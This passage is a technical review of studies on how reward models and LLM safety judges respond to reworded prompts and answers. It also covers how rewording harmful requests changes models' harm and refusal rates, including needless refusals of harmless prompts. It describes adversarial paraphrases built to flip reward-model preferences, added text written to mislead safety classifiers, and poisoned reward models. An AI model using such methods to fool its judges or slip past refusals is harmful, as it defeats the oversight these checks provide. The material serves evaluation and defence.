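*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a reward model favours the better answer, as well as whether it does. Its measure, preference confidence, is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the better answer. If a perturbation narrows the gap between the two rewards from 1.5 to 0.5, confidence falls from 0.82 to 0.62. Ranking accuracy stays the same, because the better answer still has the higher score.

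Suppose an evaluator adds typos to the prompts of six pairs, all of which the judge ranked correctly at first.

| Pair | Confidence, clean | Confidence, perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Only pair 4 is a preference reversal, since its confidence falls below 0.5, but five of the six pairs lose confidence. The mean loss is 0.08 and the standard deviation of the losses is 0.073. Two statistics follow from these figures:

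effect size = mean loss / standard deviation = 0.08 / 0.073 = 1.09

t = effect size × √(number of pairs) = 1.09 × √6 = 2.68

Zang and colleagues use a paired sign-flip permutation test to check whether such a result could be due to chance. If typos have no systematic effect, pair 2 could just as easily have gained 0.12 as lost it, and the same applies to every other pair. The test therefore flips the signs of the losses at random and recalculates t, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of recalculated values at least as large as the original t.

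Six losses have only 64 combinations of signs, so we can calculate the p-value exactly. Two combinations give a t of 2.68 or more: the observed one, and the one in which confidence also falls for pair 3. The p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

With hundreds of pairs there are too many combinations to check, so the program samples them. If c of B random flips reach the real t, then

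p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

If 31 of 999 flips reach the real value, p is (31 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.032. Adding one to both numbers prevents a p-value of zero and keeps the test slightly cautious. Zang and colleagues chose this method over an ordinary t-test because the t-test assumes that the losses roughly follow a bell curve, and they found that the losses often didn't.

### What the effect size leaves out

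A large sample can make a trivial loss statistically significant, so Zang and colleagues also require the effect size to exceed a user-chosen margin. They call a reward model that stays within these limits "suitable" for that kind of perturbation.

The effect size is described as a measure of severity, but it depends heavily on how consistent the losses in confidence are. If a perturbation lowers confidence by one percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of one point, the effect size is 1, although hardly any verdict will change. If the average loss is ten points and the standard deviation is 40, the effect size is only 0.25, but many verdicts may change. An evaluator therefore also needs the mean loss and the number of reversals.

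Confidence also changes very little when a large reward gap between two answers shrinks or grows. If the gap falls from 10 to 6, confidence falls by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A reward model with widely spread scores can therefore lose much of its preference for one answer with almost no change in this measure.

The test also counts only drops in confidence, because Zang and colleagues consider a perturbation that raises confidence harmless. This suits a search for weaknesses, but it doesn't fully measure stability, because a judge whose confidence rises whenever the answers contain headings and lists is still reacting to presentation.

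### Correcting for many tests

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models under ten perturbations, which makes 260 tests for each subject. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 13 of those tests would look significant even if no perturbation had any effect.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that an evaluator reports as significant. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k / number of tests. They then find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold and report the results with the k smallest p-values as significant.

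Suppose one reward model's ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.035, 0.048, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. Six are below 0.05. The fourth, 0.019, is just below its limit of 0.020, but the fifth and sixth are above their limits of 0.025 and 0.030, and the rest are well above theirs. Only the first four therefore count as significant under the procedure.

Zang and colleagues adapt the procedure because answer perturbations may do damage more often than prompt perturbations do. They divide each limit by the estimated chance that a perturbation of that type has no effect. If this chance is 0.5 for answer perturbations, their limits double, and the p-values of 0.035 and 0.048 would both count as significant if they came from answer perturbations.

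### Twenty-six reward models under ten perturbations

The pairs came from RM-Bench. The table gives the results for its chat questions. The number of significant losses and the mean effect size were calculated from the published results for each model.

| Perturbation | Text changed | Models with a significant loss (of 26) | Mean effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | Prompt | 2 | 0.04 |
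| Spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 | 0.03 |
| Random username added | Prompt | 12 | 0.15 |
| Random web link added | Prompt | 13 | 0.17 |
| Typos | Prompt | 11 | 0.14 |
| Longer version | Answers | 4 | 0.03 |
| Markdown formatting | Answers | 9 | 0.10 |
| Synonyms | Answers | 20 | 0.24 |
| Translation | Answers | 22 | 0.38 |
| Translation with more detail and formatting | Answers | 11 | 0.15 |

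Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed to stay suitable under both prompt and answer changes, but their detailed results don't quite match this. In those results, 22 models had at least one significant loss of confidence, 15 of them under both kinds of change and seven only when the answers changed.

Overall, answer changes caused significant losses in 51% of tests, compared with 32% for prompt changes. Synonyms and translation account for the whole difference, since the other three answer changes caused significant losses in 31% of tests.

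Translation is also a debatable example of a harmless change. The example Zang and colleagues print translates an English answer into Chinese. A user who can't read Chinese might have no preference between the two translated answers, so a judge could be right to become less confident.

Another of their examples changes the answer itself. The question is which weekday the 23rd falls on if the first of the month is a Monday. The original answer, Tuesday, is correct, but the "longer version" concludes that it is Wednesday, so a judge should lose confidence in it. One example doesn't show how common such errors were, but checking that the answers keep their meaning is as important as checking the prompts.

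The significant losses were much less common for mathematics and code than for chat and safety.

| Subject | Significant losses, as a share of 260 tests |
|---|---|
| Chat | 41% |
| Safety, requests that deserve an answer | 43% |
| Mathematics | 11% |
| Code | 6% |

Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are steadier when a task has an objective answer. Effect sizes of about 0.09 were often significant for mathematics, while several of about 0.19 weren't significant for chat, so the low figure for mathematics doesn't seem to come from a less sensitive test.

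Low starting confidence could be another explanation. A reward model that can't distinguish a correct proof from a wrong one will have a confidence near 0.5 before and after any perturbation, so it will appear steady. The effect sizes don't show the starting confidence. In *reWordBench*, however, judges that began with high accuracy on mathematics became much less accurate when the answer format changed, so a judge can be unsteady even on an objective subject.

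### Steady in one test and unsteady in another

Four models had no significant loss in the chat audit, including both versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Yet in *reWordBench*, typos reduced version 0.2's accuracy from 83% to 66%, the largest fall among the ten judges. The smaller Skywork 8B lost only four points to typos in *reWordBench* but had a significant loss in the chat audit.

Zang and colleagues put typos only in the prompt, while the *reWordBench* team also put them in the answers. The larger model may therefore be steady when the question has typos but not when the answers do. This explanation isn't certain, because the tests also used different pairs and different measures. A judge's result under one set of typos doesn't establish its general robustness.

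The prompt results are more relevant for an evaluator who misspells only the questions. But none of the 26 models was a Beaver judge, nor were any of the ten in *reWordBench*. The results make it plausible that garbled prompts disturbed the scores in TREvaL, but they don't show by how much.

### Do unsteady judges train worse models?

Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts what happens when a reward model is used to train a language model. They chose ten reward models, five with low risk in the chat audit and five with high risk. They used each one to train two copies of the same Llama 3 8B model by reinforcement learning, one on clean prompts and the other on perturbed prompts with instructions to answer in varied styles.

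GPT-5 then compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore style, format, length and language. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the second copy's win rate was −0.881. Perturbations harmed training more when the reward model was less steady.

The correlation is strong, but it is based on only ten reward models, and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.97 to −0.56. Choosing five models from each end of the scale also tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26. Each win rate comes from 100 prompts, so it has a margin of error of about ten points. The training questions and the audit both used RM-Bench's chat data, so the result may not carry over to other prompts.

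The change in ranking accuracy under perturbation had a correlation of −0.261 with the win rate, which is indistinguishable from zero. Zang and colleagues take this as evidence that lost confidence is a much better predictor than lost accuracy. They may be right, since measuring confidence picks up changes that accuracy misses. But with only ten models, the interval for the accuracy correlation runs from about −0.77 to +0.44 and overlaps the interval for the confidence correlation, so the gap between the two correlations is weaker evidence than it appears.

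### Paraphrases chosen because they reverse the verdict

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a project at ETH Zürich, tested a Beaver-7B reward model alongside two newer Skywork models and a reward model trained on deliberately poisoned data. The preference pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and from TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers repeat common falsehoods.

The researchers began with pairs of answers that the reward model ranked correctly. For each answer, they calculated how strongly the reward responded to small changes in each token. GPT-4o then reworded the most influential tokens while trying to keep the meaning. They repeated this until the reward model preferred the other answer. The prompt stayed the same.

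In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The better answer suggests deep breathing or mindfulness instead, and the worse one says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking. When both answers are reworded but keep the same basic content, the reward model scores the worse one higher.

Even this example changes more than the wording. The reworded better answer opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding", which sounds more flippant than the original. The worse answer becomes slightly more polished. Most people would probably still prefer the first answer, but perhaps by less than before.

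The method shows that some paraphrases reverse the preferences of a Beaver-7B reward model and of newer reward models, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would do so. The main results include only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before rewording and wrongly afterwards, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0% by construction. Neither figure estimates the accuracy an evaluator would see in practice.

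Testing many paraphrases can make reversals look far more common than they are. Suppose each random paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of reversing a particular preference. Someone who tries 20 paraphrases will find at least one reversal 64% of the time. Changing the most influential words, rather than paraphrasing at random, should raise that chance further.

Estimating how often verdicts change in everyday use requires paraphrases that were not selected for their effect. The closest evidence is from *reWordBench*, where paraphrasing reduced accuracy by 8 to 16 points across seven judges with published figures, so at least that share of verdicts changed. In Revel and colleagues' rewriting test, agreement with people fell by only three points. The rate probably depends on how close the two answers are in quality and how much of the text the paraphrase changes.

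The same project found that its Beaver-7B reward model was only 27.8% accurate on the unperturbed RewardBench 2 test, little better than guessing, while the two Skywork models reached 87.0% and 83.0%. The test's questions differ greatly from those Dai and colleagues used to train the Beaver judges. Still, even if the reward model's scores stayed steady when the wording changed, they would be of little use on such material if the model barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

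Deliberate attacks, such as hidden trigger words planted through training data or phrases that praise a bad answer, can also reverse a judge's preferences.

### When a judge's score doesn't depend on the question

A judge's verdicts can also be too stable. A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass every test that perturbs only the prompt, because it would ignore the prompt. It would make the same choice even if the question were replaced with an unrelated one.

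*reWordBench* shifted each letter of the prompt two places forward in the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" became "Uvca jgtg!", but left the answers readable. Nine of the ten judges still chose the better answer between 59% and 80% of the time, which suggests that some judges rely heavily on the answers alone.

The judges might have decoded the prompts, which came with an explanation of the cipher. To test this, the team also shifted each letter by 13 places, a much more common cipher that language models often know from their training data. Skywork 8B's accuracy was 66% with the familiar cipher and 60% with the unfamiliar one, and InternLM2's was 68% and 65%. If the judges had relied mainly on decoding, the familiar cipher should have raised their accuracy more.

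A judge can sometimes correctly choose the better answer without using the question. A mathematical answer may contain a visible error, and a reply that gives out someone's passport number is likely to be worse than a refusal whatever the question was. But a judge also has to detect when a fluent, accurate answer addresses the wrong question. In TREvaL, it would need to do this to give a low reward to the description of a Serbian village as an answer to a question about the name Veronica.

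An evaluator can test for this by keeping the answer and replacing its question with an unrelated one. For a cost model, the result is easy to interpret when the answer is harmful in one context and harmless in the other, because the sign of the cost should change. For a reward model, a single score isn't enough, because the two questions may have different offsets. The evaluator should instead score two answers, one written for each question, with both questions:

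| | Answer about the name Veronica | Answer about baking bread |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the name Veronica | Should score higher | Should score lower |
| Question about baking bread | Should score lower | Should score higher |

If the same answer scores higher for both questions, the reward model has failed to match the answers to their questions. Running this test alongside the typo test distinguishes a reward model that can handle misspelt questions from one whose score hardly depends on the question.

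## Do harmlessness scores hold up when a request is worded differently?

Average harm rates usually move by only a few points when an evaluator rewords the requests. Results for individual requests are less stable, and a model may refuse one wording but give harmful help with another. Safety judges also react to how an answer is presented, so a measured harm rate can change even when the answers are just as harmful.

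### What a harmlessness test needs

Wang and colleagues misspelt ordinary factual questions, which give a model little opportunity to do harm. Llama-7B's mean cost fell under the heaviest misspellings, possibly because garbled answers look less dangerous, so the drop isn't evidence that the model became better at avoiding harm.

A useful test includes requests that a model should refuse, and counts the unsafe answers. It also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen program, and counts the needless refusals.

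The evaluator also has to compare results for each request, because a model can have the same harm rate under two wordings but fail on different requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) shows a similar problem with needless refusals, using 10,000 prompts grouped into sets of paraphrases. Some models accepted one phrasing of a harmless request and refused a close paraphrase, which an overall refusal rate can hide.

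### The same requests in five forms

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test of five models on reworded harmful requests. The 370 requests came from two public benchmarks and concerned physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violence. Each had five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The team prepared every form in advance so that all the models received identical text. Each model gave one answer per form, of at most 256 tokens.

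The first figure in each cell is the percentage of answers that gave usable harmful help, and the second is the percentage that refused.

| Form | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 / 89.2 | 5.4 / 90.8 | 15.1 / 80.0 | 14.9 / 71.4 | 18.9 / 77.3 |
| Paraphrase | 7.3 / 87.6 | 7.0 / 88.4 | 13.2 / 77.8 | 14.3 / 71.6 | 13.8 / 78.9 |
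| Chinese | 13.5 / 80.8 | 6.2 / 88.6 | 15.1 / 72.4 | 7.8 / 58.6 | 20.0 / 75.4 |
| Mixed | 7.3 / 89.2 | 4.3 / 91.6 | 15.1 / 76.8 | 6.5 / 63.2 | 19.2 / 76.5 |
| Indirect question | 8.4 / 85.4 | 6.2 / 87.6 | 10.8 / 70.5 | 7.3 / 61.6 | 6.8 / 85.7 |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. The team tested each change with McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose outcome changed to check whether more of them changed in one direction than chance would explain. When the requests were in Chinese, 24 of GPT-4o-mini's answers became unsafe and 2 became safe. This was the only significant increase in unsafe answers among the 20 comparisons, while five others showed significant reductions. The tests could easily have missed small effects, because typically only about 26 requests changed outcome in a comparison.

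Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show why refusals alone are a poor measure of safety. Its refusal rate was 12.8 percentage points lower on the Chinese requests than on the originals, yet its unsafe answers fell by about half. In at least a third of its answers to the Chinese requests, it neither refused nor gave usable harmful help. The 256-token limit may have cut off some of those answers before they reached the harmful detail.

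### Requests that get a different answer

The team also counted the requests that a model answered unsafely in at least one of the five forms. To measure the opposite error, refusing harmless requests, they put 250 harmless prompts from XSTest through the same procedure. The last column gives the share of these prompts that a model answered in the original wording but refused in another form. The means are calculated from the previous table.

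| Model | Unsafe, original wording | Unsafe, mean of five forms | Unsafe, worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
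| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

Between 5% and 13% of the harmful requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in another form. Needless refusals appeared at similar rates, so rewording seems to make models less predictable in both directions. But the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

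Zhou, Yao and colleagues conclude that the original wording underestimates unsafe behaviour. That is true for someone who can try several wordings, but the share of requests that fail in at least one wording cannot fall as wordings are added, so it was almost certain to exceed the rate for the original wording alone. For someone who words a request once, the mean failure rate across the five wordings is more relevant, and for three of the five models it is lower than the rate for the original wording.

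A newer model shows the same pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested 17 systems on 20 rewordings of SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse. GPT-5.5 complied with 17.0% of the original requests, an average of 13.4% across the rewordings, and 26.1% for the worst rewording. The average may be low partly because the scoring counts unreadable answers as not complying.

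### Did the models change, or the judge?

The August study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and none of the tested models came from the same company. The judge read every answer beside the original English request, whichever version the model had received. Unlike in TREvaL, then, rewording a request couldn't affect the verdict directly. It could still do so through the answer, for example if the judge handled Chinese text badly.

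To measure random variation, the team had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 answer each of the 370 original requests five times. For DeepSeek-V3, 98% of the repeated answers differed in wording, but the safety verdict never changed on any request for either model. Chance variation therefore can't explain the new unsafe answers from GPT-4o-mini (9.2% of requests) and DeepSeek-V3 (6.2%). The team didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest increase in unsafe answers.

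A second judge, GPT-4o, scored 250 of the answers, spread evenly over the models and forms. The two judges agreed on 95.2% of the safety verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. One called 21 answers unsafe and the other 19, so the overall rates nearly matched. But these figures imply that both judges called only 14 answers unsafe, out of the 26 that at least one of them did. The second judge's verdicts therefore support the average harm rate better than the verdict on any one request.

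The human check is stronger evidence. An annotator labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the sample deliberately included extra unsafe answers. Agreement between the annotator and the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.86 for unsafe help and 0.91 for refusals.

| Language of the sample | Answers | Kappa, unsafe help | Kappa, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
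| Chinese | 55 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Mixed | 55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Agreement on unsafe help is about 0.1 lower for non-English answers, although the paper says it doesn't degrade. The samples are small enough that this difference could be chance. Agreement is high in all three rows, so poor handling of Chinese is unlikely to explain the main results.

A small error rate could still inflate the share of requests that fail in at least one form, because each extra form gives the judge another chance to flag a safe answer by mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, independently in each of the four new forms, about 4% of requests would seem to become unsafe. The repeated answers make purely random errors of this size unlikely, but neither they nor one annotator's review of 185 answers can rule out errors that occur only with certain forms.

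*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that false alarms inflate the measured harm rate in safety tests that collect many answers to a request and count the request as a failure if a judge flags any of them. People checked 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful and agreed about only 1,437 of them (22%). Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these answers, though this test was harder than usual because it excluded answers that the first judge had considered safe.

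The August team also checked whether rewording had changed the request itself. Claude judged that the harmful intent survived in 92% to 94% of the paraphrased, translated and mixed requests, but in only 82.4% of the indirect questions. Excluding the rewordings that lost the intent barely changed the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that failed in at least one form fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. But Claude judged both the intent and the answers, so the two checks aren't independent.

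### How presentation affects safety judges

Zang and colleagues found reward models about as unsteady on safety prompts as on ordinary chat. Safety classifiers have a similar weakness. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe answers, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with them at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which answers were harmful.

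Stories made the most difference, and bulleted lists made little. The last column is calculated from the error rates. A perfect judge would give 50% both times.

| Safety classifier | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |
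| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |

Three classifiers would have rated the model safer, and the fourth would have rated it slightly more dangerous. Each percentage in the two middle columns is based on 50 answers, so WildGuard's missed harmful answers rose from one to six. The HarmBench classifier's change, from six to 18, is harder to attribute to chance. The same study found that altering answers to mislead a judge could make one classifier miss every harmful answer.

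Smaller changes in wording can also reverse a safety label. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report that one classifier gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe. They paraphrased answers and tested six classifiers, counting a reversal if any paraphrase changed an answer's label.

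Paraphrasing reversed a classifier's verdict on under 1% of the answers it had confidently rated safe and 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. The high figures may come from very few answers, since some of the published percentages are consistent with small samples. For example, the 83.33% reported for uncertain cases could be five out of six. A small language model wrote and checked the paraphrases, and it may have softened some of the harmful answers.

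Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how an apology affects the verdicts of 11 LLM judges. In the first test, each judge compared an answer with the same answer with an apology added at the start, so the right verdict was a tie. The first column of figures gives the share of verdicts for the apologetic version minus the share for the original. In the second test, the judges compared answers from two language models, and the last column shows how far a model's win rate moved when all its answers opened with an apology.

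| Judge | Net preference for apologetic copy | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 points | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83 points | +13 points |
| Command R Plus | −2 points | +1 point |
| Command R | −49 points | −8 points |

The effect was much smaller when the answers really differed, but a 15-point shift could still reverse a close comparison. The two GPT-4 judges would favour a model that had only learned to apologise, while Command R would penalise it. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier. The study measured preferences between answers, so its figures don't convert into harm rates.

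Newer judges vary widely in how often added text reverses their verdicts. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short texts around each of 600 replies, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. In the worst case, this reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, although its verdict changed on only 0.5% of replies when it judged the same text again. The worst case was 12.3% for Llama Guard 4 and below 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. People examined 100 of the reversals and confirmed 90 as judge errors. The team wrote the added texts to test for weaknesses, so these rates don't show how often ordinary variation in style misleads a judge.

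### Rewording the judge's instructions

An LLM judge's scores also depend on how its own instructions are worded. Zhang (2026, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and gave them all to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the August study. The measured harm rate for one fixed set of DeepSeek V3 answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across versions. For GPT-4.1, it varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which version was most accurate.

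Most of the variation came from copyright, where the harm rate changed by up to 39.6 points. It changed by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. The August study had no copyright requests and used the same instructions throughout, so this weakness probably had little effect on its comparisons between forms. Different instructions might still have raised or lowered all its harm rates.

When a safety policy is reworded, a judge's verdict should change only if the policy's meaning changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) contrasts two cases. A Claude Haiku judge changed its verdict from unsafe to safe when "must not" in the policy was replaced with "is prohibited from", which means the same thing. A borderline marketing email was correctly judged unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one.

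### When a changed harm rate means changed safety

The errors that Eiras and colleagues measured could produce changes as large as most of those in the August study. Suppose 15% of a model's answers are harmful, and rewording the requests leads it to answer in the form of stories that are just as harmful. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, the measured harm rate would fall from about 32% to about 22%. Only one change in the August study was larger than this drop. Showing that safety hadn't improved would require human labels for each wording.

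Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed closely with the human annotator, so the August results are more trustworthy, though some are better supported than others. GPT-4o-mini's 5.9-point increase in unsafe answers to Chinese requests is probably a real change in safety, because its refusals fell by 8.4 points and the annotator largely agreed with the judge on Chinese answers. Among the other four models, unsafe answers rose by about one point for two, didn't change for one and fell for one, whereas all four should have shown increases similar to GPT-4o-mini's if the judge had simply been too severe on Chinese text.

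DeepSeek-V3's fall from 18.9% to 6.8% on indirect questions is harder to interpret. Its refusals rose by 8.4 points, which suggests that the model behaved more cautiously. But according to the judge, about one in six of the indirect questions had lost the original harmful intent, so some answers may have been safer only because the questions were less harmful. The published human check groups answers by language and doesn't give separate results for indirect questions. To measure how much of the fall reflects safer behaviour, people would need to label a sample of those answers, leaving out the questions that had lost their harmful intent.

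## Can the judges be made steadier, and at what cost?

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 made reward models' preferences somewhat less sensitive to wording. Three retrained the model, and the fourth corrected its scores without retraining. The repairs often reduced accuracy on clean text, and they worked better against some perturbations than others. None of the four teams had people check whether the repaired judges chose better answers.

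### Steadiness without accuracy

A program that gives every answer a score of 5 is perfectly steady but useless, because it can only rank a pair at random. Its drop rate is 0%, no perturbation reverses its preferences, and its preference confidence stays at 0.5.

A milder form of this problem can affect any repair. Researchers usually measure steadiness by how far ranking accuracy falls from clean to perturbed text. If one judge falls from 90% to 75% and another from 70% to 65%, the second is steadier, but the first is right more often on both kinds of text. A repair that makes the fall smaller is therefore an improvement only if it also raises accuracy on perturbed text.

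### Penalising different scores for a paraphrase

The *reWordBench* team trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. They used HelpSteer2, a public dataset with numerical ratings of answers, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each answer. Write s for the rating of answer y and y′ for its paraphrase. The loss for one answer is

loss = (R(x, y) − s)² + α · (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

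The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second pulls the two scores together. The team set α to 10, which makes the second term very strong. Suppose an answer has a rating of 3, and the model scores it 2.9 and its paraphrase 2.4. The loss is 0.01 + 2.5 = 2.51. If the model scored both at 2.6, the loss would be only 0.16, even though the original answer's score would be less accurate.

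The table compares this model with one trained without the penalty. The categories come from RewardBench, and the transformed columns show averages over the benchmark's rewritten versions.

| Category | Clean, standard | Clean, with penalty | Transformed, standard | Transformed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat with subtle differences | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
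| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

With the penalty, accuracy on untransformed text fell in every category. On subtle chat, the penalty cut the loss of accuracy under transformation from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but slightly more than half of that improvement came from the lower accuracy on untransformed text. On safety, the penalised model was less accurate on both transformed and untransformed text, so its greater steadiness was no benefit. The team suggests that HelpSteer2 contains too few safety examples.

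For ordinary chat, the penalised model would be more accurate overall only if at least 42% of the texts were as heavily altered as those in the benchmark. The team would probably consider this threshold too high, because they think accuracy on the unaltered RewardBench overstates how good a standard model is. Some of that accuracy may come from quirks of the test, such as the boxed answers in its mathematics questions.

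The gain carried over to transformations the model had not trained on. With paraphrases excluded, the accuracy loss on chat fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. On subtle chat it fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrases hardly changed (6.6 and 6.4). The penalty may therefore make scores less sensitive to text in general, which would also explain the lower clean accuracy.

To check how much the penalty contributed, the team trained a third model that treated each paraphrase as an extra example with the original's rating. Its accuracy on chat fell by 12.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the standard model and 7.9 for the penalised one. Extra data alone therefore gave less than half of the gain in steadiness.

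In these experiments, the team paraphrased only the answers. Paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in preliminary tests. The results are therefore weak evidence that the penalty would help with misspelt questions like those in TREvaL.

The team then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Llama-3-70B-Instruct preferred the penalised model's choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the training paraphrases, so the reward model may have learned to favour wording that this judge favours. Among pairs of answers of nearly equal length, the penalised model won 58% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 57% on another. These samples had only 100 to 250 pairs, so each figure could be off by six to ten points.

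### Teaching a reward model what should matter

The penalty trains a reward model to ignore differences but not to recognize which ones are important. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that tries to teach both.

Crome starts with existing preference pairs. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. For example, if an answer says that tides occur because the Moon's gravity pulls on the sea, Gemini might write a version that attributes them to the wind. These two answers form a "causal" pair, with the original labelled better.

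For a "neutral" pair, Crome puts two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, two answers about tides should score equally under a question about renewing a passport, because neither is useful there. Many of these pairs also differ in length or formatting, so the tie label teaches the model that such features should not raise a score by themselves, without anyone having to list the irrelevant features in advance.

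The causal pairs use the ordinary preference loss. With d for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a neutral pair is

tie loss = −½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. The printed formula has an extra minus sign that would push the scores of tied answers apart, contrary to the paper's explanation. Before training, the team discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles confidently and correctly.

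Crome's main baseline is RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons in which the question is irrelevant. RRM reuses answers from the existing dataset, so it can't isolate one quality of an answer as Crome's rewrites try to do. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Category | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.26% | 97.21% | 96.28% |
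| Chat with subtle differences | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| Safety | 69.30% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
| Reasoning | 91.17% | 94.35% | 95.70% |
| Average | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |

Crome had a higher average than RRM in all six combinations of base model and reward-model type that the team tested. It was less accurate than the standard model on ordinary chat in all six, but by at most 1.5 points. Crome improved clean accuracy overall, which the paraphrase penalty did not.

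The team also rebuilt most of the *reWordBench* transformations. Crome did better than the other two methods on 21 of 23, though it hadn't trained on any of the transformations. But a judge can be more accurate on transformed text without being steadier. In a version of the experiment where the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote the training pairs, average accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | Clean | Transformed | Fall |
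|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.61% | 59.97% | 20.6 points |
| RRM | 82.53% | 64.68% | 17.9 points |
| Crome | 85.15% | 67.90% | 17.3 points |

Crome was clearly steadier than the standard model but barely steadier than RRM. Most of its advantage over RRM on transformed text already appeared on clean text. Srivastava and colleagues take the success with Gemma-3-27B as a sign that the causal method matters more than the writing model's knowledge. The experiment can't settle this, because Gemma-3-27B is still three times the size of the reward model it helped to train.

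The team also tried paraphrases as neutral pairs, but they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's quality, which makes the tie label wrong. Adding any of the kinds of neutral pair they tested worked better than using causal pairs alone. Pairs that used unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on clean text, and pairs made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content gave the best accuracy on transformed text.

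GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome and the standard model chose from sets of up to 32. Larger sets produced fewer ties, but Crome won about 67% of the untied comparisons whether the sets held four answers or 32.

### Searching for a reward model's own mistakes

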